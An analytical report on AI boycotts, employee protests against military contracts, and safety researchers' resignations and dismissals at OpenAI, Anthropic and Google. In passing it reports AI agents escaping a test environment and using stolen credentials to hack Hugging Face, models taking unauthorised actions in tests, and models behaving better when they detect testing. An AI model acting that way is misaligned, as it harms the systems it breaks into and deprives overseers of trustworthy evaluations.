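### Switching or giving up AI

QuitGPT encouraged people to try other chatbots, which made the boycott easy to join but meant it did little to shrink the industry. If 200,000 subscribers move from ChatGPT to Claude at the same price, OpenAI loses $48 million a year, Anthropic gains $48 million, and together they still have the same amount to spend on building more powerful models.

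Switching can even make the industry bigger. Someone who stops using the free version of ChatGPT saves OpenAI the roughly $3 it spends serving her. If she then pays $20 a month for Claude, the industry's revenue rises by $240 a year. Lee reports that Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day. Some of those new subscribers may never have paid for ChatGPT.

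QuitGPT can achieve its aim without reducing total spending on AI. Its organisers say they are "not an anti-AI movement", and by moving money to a company that refused a military demand, its supporters give other companies a reason to refuse similar demands. But someone who thinks that all frontier companies are risking a catastrophe needs a different kind of boycott.

### Marcus's call to boycott generative AI

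On 9 September 2026, Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI until the companies can make it trustworthy. He mainly objects that companies are giving large language models access to the internet and growing power over the world even though the models are unpredictable. He doesn't object to older kinds of AI, such as search engines and route planners, which he says have never unexpectedly hacked a website. He had hoped for regulation when he testified in the US Senate in 2023, but has since lost faith in the government.

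One practical objection is that people can no longer avoid AI completely. *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026), an article by a marketing firm published by KESQ, points out that AI already runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. This only partly answers Marcus, because much of that is the kind of AI he accepts. But many search engines and email services now include generative AI, and their users can't always turn it off. A boycott could still target subscriptions and chatbots, which people can give up.

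Marcus expects critics to ask about China, and replies that it is time "to make a deal with China". A boycott might show politicians that voters want such a deal, but it can't produce one. If American customers stopped paying for AI and no deal followed, American companies would lose revenue while Chinese companies kept most of theirs. The boycott would affect Chinese companies only if people in China joined it or their government agreed to a pause.

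I think incentives are a bigger problem. To satisfy Marcus, the companies would have to make their models reliable or start again with a different technology, which would cost them far more than dropping a political donation. And if customers boycott every company until all of them change, a company that changes first gains nothing. Marcus could fix that by exempting any company that stops deploying models it can't control.

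Marcus's proposal also lacks what Bregman thinks a boycott needs, since it has many targets and asks people to give up a useful product that has no close substitute. The measured response was small: his post had 253 likes and 141 comments at one count, and nobody seems to have reported a fall in the use of generative AI after it. Hubinger's warning had just reached a huge audience, so a lack of public attention wasn't the obstacle. QuitGPT's organisers say their first Instagram post also reached a huge audience, with 20 million views, but that post asked people to do something that took only a few minutes.

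## What happened when AI workers refused military contracts?

Google employees fought over a Pentagon contract eight years before OpenAI's staff did, and they won within two months. Campaigners still cite that victory more often than any other, though most of it has since been undone.

### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, which analysts otherwise had to watch for hours. In March 2018 employees and the public learned that Google was supplying AI for it. In April about 3,000 employees, or about 3.5% of Google's roughly 85,000 staff, signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and to promise never to build "warfare technology". Around a dozen employees resigned.

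In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

The employees didn't get everything they had asked for. Google finished the existing contract, and its principles still allowed military work in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In August 2018 employees found out about Project Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and wrote another protest letter. Belfield quotes two anonymous employees who complained that opposing one dubious project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

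Google then gradually abandoned its refusals. In December 2022 it won a share of the cloud contract that replaced JEDI. In February 2025 it deleted from its principles the ban on weapons and surveillance it had adopted in June 2018. Demis Hassabis, who in 2019 had told researchers to "vote with their feet", co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help support national security. Ten months later the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI portal for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model on it.

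### The KAIST boycott

In April 2018, roughly 50 academics from about 30 countries pledged to boycott KAIST until the university's president ruled out autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, organised the pledge. The president ruled out such weapons almost immediately, and Walsh called off the boycott within a week.

KAIST gave up very little. It said it had never intended to build such weapons, and it kept its new defence research centre and its partnership with Hanwha. So the boycott may have produced a public promise without changing any research. The promise still gives staff and foreign partners something to hold the university to. There is no public evidence that KAIST has broken it, but outsiders can see little of what a defence laboratory does.

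### Why researchers had so much power

Belfield wrote his analysis soon after these successes. He judged the bargaining power of AI workers by five factors that he took from research on labour economics:

1. What the employer sells. AI services need constant upkeep, so a company can't stockpile them before a strike, and many depend on the public's goodwill.
2. The rules of bargaining. These favoured employers, because few technology workers belonged to unions.
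3. How the employer produces it. AI companies relied on highly skilled people and couldn't run on a skeleton crew.
4. The labour market. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, a sign that there were too few of them.
5. Commitment to acting together. Researchers went to the same conferences, shared professional norms and seemed willing to quit.

Four of the five favoured the workers. In an appendix, Belfield also described AI researchers as "veto players", meaning people whose agreement is needed for any change. He argued that the US could use AI widely in weapons only if the government, the companies' managers and their employees all agreed, and that many employees didn't.

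That was a fair description of Google in 2018, but it doesn't fit the whole industry. Employees can veto a project only if their company can't replace them, and a company can veto it only if the government can't find another supplier. Belfield said only that activism had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the US military and technology companies. His claim of a temporary pause has held up better than his suggestion of lasting complications.

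Researchers were also less united against military work than the Maven letter suggested. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers. Most of them strongly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons, but they were much less opposed to other military uses, and few objected strongly to logistics software. In a smaller survey, published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, most of the 160 or so American AI professionals who replied felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon projects.

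Both surveys predate ChatGPT, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and the hiring of thousands of people who never knew the small research community Belfield described. Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey since. If opinion is still divided the same way, a campaign against autonomous weapons will get far more support inside a company than a campaign against all military work.

### Project Nimbus and the dismissals

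In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. That autumn, more than 90 Google workers and more than 300 Amazon workers backed an anonymous letter opposing it. They feared that Israel would use the technology for surveillance of Palestinians and other abuses, but neither company withdrew from the contract.

The protests grew during the war in Gaza. In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 within a week. Nimbus continued, and Google said the contract covered ordinary work for government ministries and wasn't aimed at sensitive or classified military work.

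Pi and colleagues attribute the difference from Maven mainly to the Nimbus contract, which they say prevents Google from withdrawing its services. In 2018 Google only had to let a small contract expire, whereas leaving Nimbus would have meant breaking a large one with a government. The workers may also have had less power. Many of those who protested in 2024 weren't AI researchers, and Google had cut 12,000 jobs the year before, so it could probably replace them more easily than the specialists Belfield had in mind.

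The dismissals may also have discouraged others from protesting. Nobody can measure how many employees kept quiet afterwards, but the next big letter at Google had far fewer signatures than the one about Maven.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Employees at Microsoft had more success in 2025. A group called No Azure for Apartheid wanted the company to end all its contracts with the Israeli military. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.) Its members interrupted company events and, in August, occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of those involved.

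That same month *The Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered a review. On 25 September, Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, because the company's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

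The protesters had demanded far more than this, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including those for cybersecurity. The journalists probably deserve most of the credit, since Microsoft began its review because of their report, and Smith thanked *The Guardian* for it. The report gave Microsoft a specific breach of its own rules to act on. But the protests also helped, because they had made it harder for the company to let the story fade.

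### Google in 2026

In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees signed a letter against military uses of the company's AI. That was about 0.3% of a workforce of roughly 190,000, less than a tenth of the share who had signed the Maven letter. Who signed matters more than how many, since a few dozen leading researchers could worry Google more than thousands of other staff. Google didn't change course after the letter. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that Google's model was still on GenAI.mil in August.

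Some staff at Google DeepMind in London have turned to a union instead. They want an agreement that lets them refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that could help a government kill civilians indiscriminately or spy on people. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, says much of the campaign grew out of concern about how the Israeli military was using DeepMind's technology. One organiser also worried about authoritarian governments in general, including the US government.

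After talks with management failed, two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that rules on union recognition. They asked it to confirm they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in *WIRED*, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, while Steinhorn puts it at 1,200. A union official said management had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

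The ballot had not taken place by the start of December. Even a clear win might not give staff the right they want most, to negotiate over the company's contracts, because DeepMind argues that the law would only cover matters such as holiday pay and hours. If so, staff would have to persuade the company to discuss its contracts voluntarily. Steinhorn's sources think DeepMind would be afraid to lose its staff, and they want to organise before AI can do their jobs. However, her article relies on supporters of the union, and their confidence that DeepMind couldn't withstand a strike is untested.

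### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute was different because it was the company's leaders who refused. Anthropic had worked with the military for more than a year. Through the data company Palantir, its model Claude had become part of the Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of Project Maven. Anthropic's terms barred only two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

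Those terms allowed a lot of military work. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether the US had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He added that such use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. Many employees who signed the Maven letter would have refused much more than Anthropic did.

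Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a later court opinion to describe how the dispute developed. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that could endanger military systems. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

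The refusal cost Anthropic a contract worth an estimated $200 million, about 1.2% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The label could cost more, since it stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. An investment firm linked to Donald Trump Jr. dropped plans to put hundreds of millions of dollars into the company. But Anthropic gained subscribers and a reputation for standing by its rules. It could afford to refuse, which might not be true of a smaller company that depended on the military.

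Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had imposed it under two laws. In August, a judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

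Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), Morse predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request seems to have still been pending in late November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

### Did the customers go without?

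The Pentagon found a replacement for Anthropic on the day its deadline for the company expired, when OpenAI announced a deal. Moving the military's systems took longer. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. It missed its own deadline for the switch because Claude was built into so many systems (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

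Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both, though he has an obvious reason to say so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, but attributed the difference mostly to features those systems lacked, such as the ability to build AI agents. So the military may have lost some quality for a while, but there is no sign that it had to give up any kind of work.

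The earlier refusals had similar results. When Google left Project Maven, other companies took over and Palantir became the main one. The programme has also continued since Anthropic left. After Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, *The Guardian* reported that the unit had quickly moved its recordings out of Microsoft's data centre and planned to store them with Amazon.

One supplier's refusal can still change the terms a customer gets from another. The Pentagon rejected two limits that Anthropic insisted on. After protests from staff and customers, including those who joined QuitGPT, OpenAI later added a surveillance ban to its own contract that is close to one of those limits. Without Anthropic's refusal, few people would have known what to demand of OpenAI. This is the best evidence that refusing can have such an effect, provided the Pentagon keeps to the new wording.

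A refusal may also make the next one less effective. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whoever made it, and that his first priority was to have several. Small defence companies benefited as well. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals and investors suddenly started calling them.

Suppose a customer can use any one of n suppliers, and each would refuse a particular task with probability q. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is qⁿ. With q at 0.5, a customer with one supplier has a 50% chance of finding nobody to do the task, while a customer with four has a chance of about 6%. But companies don't decide independently. The chance that all four refuse could be much higher if their workers organised together, or lower than 6% if each company saw a rival's refusal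 as an opportunity to win business.

Persuading one company to refuse isn't enough to stop the military from using AI in a certain way. Laws that bind every supplier, or a refusal that spreads across the industry, would do far more. A worker who only wants to avoid taking part has an easier task, since Google's staff did stop working on Maven, regardless of who took over.

### Why some wins lasted

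Pi and colleagues offer the broadest comparison of such campaigns, though most of their cases don't involve the military. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which produced 296 results, and added cases from news reports and two earlier studies. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates, which they narrowed to 43.

They found that campaigns did better when people could trace the harm to a particular decision, when allies and publicity raised the pressure, when the institution had an easy alternative, when someone could enforce a result, and when campaigners framed the issue well. Strength in one of these didn't make up for weakness in another. In four cases with clear harm and an easy alternative, including the British exam-grading algorithm of 2020, the institution gave way within the year.

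The campaign against Project Nimbus had allies and publicity but failed. Pi and colleagues give two reasons: the harm was still in the future, and the demand threatened Google's core interests. The second is more convincing, because by 2024 the protesters were objecting to a war that was already going on, although they couldn't show exactly what the Israeli military did with Google's services. The study credits employees with a role in "ending Project Maven", but they ended only Google's part in it.

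The cost of keeping a promise seems to explain a lot about how long it lasts.

| What the company or university did | Cost of sticking to it | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google stayed out of the Pentagon's main cloud contract | High, with billions of dollars at stake | About 4 years |
| Google banned weapons work | Low in 2018, but rising as the military bought more AI | 6 years and 8 months |
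| KAIST ruled out autonomous weapons without human control | Very low, if it never planned to build them | Over 8 years, with no known breach |
| Microsoft cut off services to one Israeli unit | Low, since it kept its other contracts | Over 14 months, with no known reversal |

Four cases can't prove a rule, and the last row could look different in five years. Still, the pattern makes sense. A company has little reason to reverse a decision to give up one small contract, but it has more reason each year to return to a whole market that keeps growing. The demands that would matter most are therefore the hardest to secure permanently.

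Google's executives wrote the weapons ban and could delete it without asking anyone. By the time they did, many of the people who had won it had left, and those who remained had seen what happened to the Nimbus protesters. A promise in a law or a union agreement would be harder to drop, which is a good argument for what the DeepMind staff are trying to do. But even a legally binding promise needs people to enforce it. In one case Pi and colleagues studied, Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace an algorithm that set disabled people's care budgets, and it still hadn't fully done so by 2026.

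Starting early probably helps too. The Maven campaign began when the contract was small, and the KAIST campaign began when the research centre had just opened. The Nimbus campaign began after Google had signed a contract it couldn't leave. Workers who object to military projects have the best chance before the company signs, so they need to know what it is negotiating. That is difficult when the work is classified, and a right to be told about new contracts may be almost as useful to DeepMind's staff as a right to refuse them.

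## What happened when AI researchers quit or threatened to quit?

The most successful threat to quit in the AI industry was over Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI. It did not concern weapons, and it did not improve safety. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to fire Altman. Altman had a deal to return less than five days after he was fired.

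### Why the revolt of 2023 was no victory for safety

The threat worked because it carried little risk for employees and was easy to believe. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone, so nobody who signed risked unemployment. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, and those shares might have been worth far less without Altman. The board could meet the main demand with a single decision, and everyone would know whether it had.

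A threat to quit over safety would lack most of these advantages. If the same employees had demanded that OpenAI hold back its next model for six months, their shares would probably have lost value. Microsoft would have had little reason to hire people who wanted to build more slowly, and the employees would have disagreed about whether a six-month delay was necessary. Some would have signed, but surely fewer than 700.

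The revolt also weakened the people most likely to support such a demand. OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit whose mission was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and it could fire the chief executive if he endangered that mission. Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* that three directors who focused on the dangers of highly capable AI lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, later told her, "There was no turning back after that," though he had no inside knowledge of the dispute.

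The staff made the strongest threat AI workers have ever made, and they made it to protect Altman from the directors whose job was to restrain him. This doesn't mean they were rejecting safety. The board never said publicly that it had fired Altman over a safety dispute, and some of those who signed may have thought that OpenAI's collapse would help less careful companies.

### The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024

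Kokotajlo quit in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it came close to building AI that could do most work as well as people. In May, Sutskever and Jan Leike left too. They had led the "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

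Kokotajlo said that by August only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term dangers of AI remained. Those who left had made no joint threat, unlike the employees who backed Altman. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman.

OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team and moved some of its remaining members to other teams, where they could do similar work. It also created a safety and security committee, which at first included Altman. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. The criticism may have hastened these changes, but OpenAI was releasing more capable models every few months and might have made them anyway. Leike had wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for those models, and neither the committee nor the board appointment did that.

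The departures didn't change OpenAI's position on regulation either. That summer it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith".

Former OpenAI staff did win more freedom to criticise the company. Secret agreements had bound them to a promise not to do so, and people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The news site Vox reported the terms days after Leike left. Altman apologised, and OpenAI soon released former employees from the promise and said it would not take their shares.

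The press deserves much of the credit for this, because OpenAI gave way only after the terms became public and it could hardly defend them. But Kokotajlo's refusal helped expose them, and two famous researchers resigned that same week, so people were already asking why staff were leaving. OpenAI gave up little, and the concession made no model safer, but it reduced the financial risk of criticizing the company later. When Jacob Coxon called OpenAI irresponsible in September 2026, he still owned shares in it, which he might have lost under the old terms.

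### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of several frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter asking for tools that would make it possible to slow down automated AI development. Nolan (2026) gives that figure in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, while Curi says only that more than 1,000 people signed. Nobody seems to have reported that the signatories threatened to leave. The request was modest, since someone can want the ability to slow down without thinking it is time to use it, and this probably helped the letter attract so many signatures.

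OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their training, which Nolan attributes partly to the concern staff had expressed. But that same month, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests. The companies paused while they investigated these incidents, and would have found it hard to justify carrying on as normal even if no employee had complained.

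The pause at OpenAI didn't last long. On 28 August the company began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best released model. If the letter had any lasting effect at that point, it may have been on the words people used. Its supporters called for "pacing the frontier", and in September Amodei used almost the same phrase as the title of his essay.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

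Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

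He criticised both of his employers. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He asked other researchers whether they should stay quiet because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

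Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of a specific breach, and he told Axios that he hadn't seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, although Curi describes him as having attacked the company's safety practices. He feared that competition would lead Anthropic to compromise safety later, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

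Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he quit two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares. That makes him more believable than someone who leaves with a fortune tied to the company, because he would not profit if talk of all-powerful AI raised the company's value. He owned shares in a competitor, but his post was at least as harsh about OpenAI as about Anthropic.

#### How the story reached the press

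By the next evening, the post had over 115 million views. Coxon had given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, so the attention wasn't entirely spontaneous.

Coxon may also have had professional help with publicity. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say DEY., a public relations firm that represents many well-known AI safety advocates, booked his interviews. One of them said DEY. had also arranged interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. Coxon had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation.

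Pirate Wires's coverage is not neutral, since it describes the public reaction as a "panic" that Coxon stirred up. If its sources are right, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, which is a reason to trust him less. But his most important claim was about what people inside the companies believe, and several of those people confirmed it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He gave his own estimate of the risk and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to develop such a plan. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that researchers could only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour, and that companies kept building them because of commercial pressure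 and fear of less responsible rivals.

#### Why this resignation, and not an earlier one?

Others had quit just as publicly that year and drawn far less response. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes one week in February when Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" and a plan to study poetry, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with a *New York Times* article opposing ads in ChatGPT. Sharma was more senior than Coxon and knew more about safety.

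Coxon thinks the difference was timing, because AI models had only recently broken out of their test environments. His message was also simpler than Sharma's, he had prepared the press coverage, and two senior colleagues immediately backed him. Any of these could explain a lot of the attention. Coxon's resignation came two months after a swarm of AI agents hacked a company, and a researcher who resigns hoping for the same effect can't control that kind of timing, though they can prepare the press coverage.

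#### What followed

Within weeks, Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI development. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) places the essay after Hubinger's post. President Trump described calls for a slowdown as a "HOAX" that would only hurt the United States in its competition with China. OpenAI and Anthropic both continued training more powerful models.

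Company leaders had already begun to move towards a slowdown before Coxon's post, so it may not have prompted Amodei's essay. On Sunday 6 September, two days before the post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. The July incidents and the staff letter could have pushed Amodei in the same direction. Coxon and Hubinger more plausibly affected when the essay appeared and how many people read it. Amodei could hardly stay silent after Anthropic's own head of alignment science had said that the company had no plan for superintelligence.

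The existential risk warning in Anthropic's prospectus is even weaker evidence. US law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks before they list on the stock market, and Anthropic had confidentially filed for its listing in June. Coxon may have made the warning blunter, but it would probably have appeared in some form without him.

### Did researchers change company policy?

Researchers and other employees say they helped turn OpenAI towards regulation, which is the broadest influence they claim. Curi reports that the company backed a bill in Illinois that would require more transparency and, at the last minute, one in California on independent audits. That is a big change from 2024, when the company fought SB 1047 and ignored the former employees who objected.

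Some of the best evidence for this influence comes from people who dislike it. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer seemed to lead on policy. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. But the source who complained about OpenAI is hardly impartial, and someone annoyed that a company has stopped supporting the administration's position may rather blame its staff than accept that its executives changed their minds. A White House official disagreed with the complaint and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

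Three other explanations fit the same facts. The first is the November 2026 midterm elections. As the public grew more hostile to AI, fighting regulation became more embarrassing, and that may also have influenced Brockman's decision to drop his second donation. The second is the safety incidents, which drew attention to what the models could do. This explanation fits OpenAI's own account that its policies follow from its technology. The third is that some regulation had come to look inevitable. A company that expects a bill to pass can gain goodwill by supporting it, and may get to influence the details. OpenAI's last-minute support in California looks a lot like this.

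These explanations can all be partly true, and researchers may have had an effect by strengthening the other causes. A lobbyist who says that a bill will pass anyway is more persuasive if the company's best scientists also want it to pass. An executive who is worried about an election may worry more if a well-known employee is likely to criticise the company publicly the week before.

Comparing companies that faced the same public pressure but had fewer outspoken researchers would help show how much influence researchers have. Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay even though xAI has almost no safety staff, so a company's leader can endorse slowing down without a revolt by staff. That counts against giving researchers much credit for what executives say. The case for researchers' influence is stronger when a company supports a particular bill, which commits it to more than praising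 an essay does, but the evidence is still mostly researchers' own accounts.

### OpenAI's three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three later published a letter about what happened, and OpenAI defended the dismissals on X on 9 October, which is sometimes mistakenly given as the date of the dismissals.

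OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes an earlier statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and says they allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI hasn't said what the information was. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

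The researchers give a different account. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

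Both sides could be telling the truth as they see it. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more readily when it dislikes what an outsider has learned. METR published its report on the incident in late August, about a month before the news of the dismissals. To judge between the two accounts, one would need to know what the researchers shared, whether their managers had approved similar exchanges before, and how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rules for commercial reasons.

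Other OpenAI employees had criticised the company openly, and some had funded a political group opposed to the one Brockman supported, but none is known to have been dismissed. This partly supports OpenAI's claim that it didn't punish the three for their opinions. It also suggests that the company tolerates public argument much better than staff deciding for themselves what outsiders may see. The freedom to share information may matter more for safety, because outside evaluators can do little with an employee's opinion if they can't see the evidence for it.

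The three researchers say the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals has made colleagues less willing to disagree. That is plausible even if the company was within its rights. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't be sure her own emails to METR are safe, so she may stop sending them.

### The disputes of November 2026

Staff were still arguing, though. On 24 November, Axios reported serious disagreements inside OpenAI and Anthropic, citing interviews with more than two dozen unnamed people. According to Wright's summary of the report, some employees feared their companies' unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely. Some wanted to halt all training of new models. Others still thought that people would be able to control AI however capable it became.

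Much of the worry was about testing. Models increasingly detect when researchers are testing them and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had warned in September that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". If he is right, a dangerous model could pass a company's own safety tests, and employees who have watched those tests closely would be among the first to notice.

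Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic announced its six-week delay in training its next model. The article itself is unlikely to have been the cause, since companies rarely reschedule a large training run within six days. Staff may have contributed to the decision, as they had been making their case long before the article. But Amodei had also said, after the company's record stock market debut the week before the report, that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and investors and regulators were watching to see whether it would.

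Nobody knows how many employees share these fears. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small fraction of two companies with thousands of staff, and contented employees have less reason to talk to a journalist. The July letter is better evidence of how widespread the concern is, though its request was much milder than a halt to training.

### Did the departures leave safety teams weaker?

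Losing nearly half of its specialists on long-term risk in a few months must have hurt OpenAI in the short run, especially as the first to leave included the two leaders of its best-known safety team. But the team was weak before they left. Leike said it was already short of computing power. Kokotajlo said that people focused on the dangers of advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized" and that colleagues had become wary of publishing research on those dangers. If safety staff had already lost most of their influence, their departures hurt OpenAI less than one would expect from the number who left.

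One AI safety researcher, who has advised many people about leaving frontier companies, says few of them really left in protest. Most found these companies very unpleasant places to work and thought they could do better research elsewhere, and most have never directly criticised their former employers. He usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though this depends on their skills.

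Others think this understates the protest. One counted about six people who had used their departure from OpenAI to criticise its attitude to risk, and thought that almost everyone who left in the previous year had made a fairly prominent public statement about leaving. A former OpenAI researcher said he left partly because he didn't trust the company's leaders, but not because of any particular safety policy, since he thought it was hard to know which policies were right. That distinction may explain some of the disagreement.

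People who leave because they can't do good work usually go on to do it elsewhere. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in 2024. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project. Coxon later praised its scenario, *AI 2027*. So the world may have lost little safety research when they moved, but OpenAI lost people who could have put that research into practice there and objected when the company didn't.

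OpenAI may also have lost some of its ability to notice its own mistakes. Kokotajlo warned that the majority and the company's incentives determine which opinions sound reasonable at work, so it isn't surprising if staff conclude that their own company should win the race. Each worried employee who leaves makes those who remain look a little more eccentric. Hirschman made the same point about parents who abandon a failing school, and Kokotajlo saw it from inside the company. Even so, he regrets only that he didn't leave sooner. He thinks he probably did some good at OpenAI and learned a lot.

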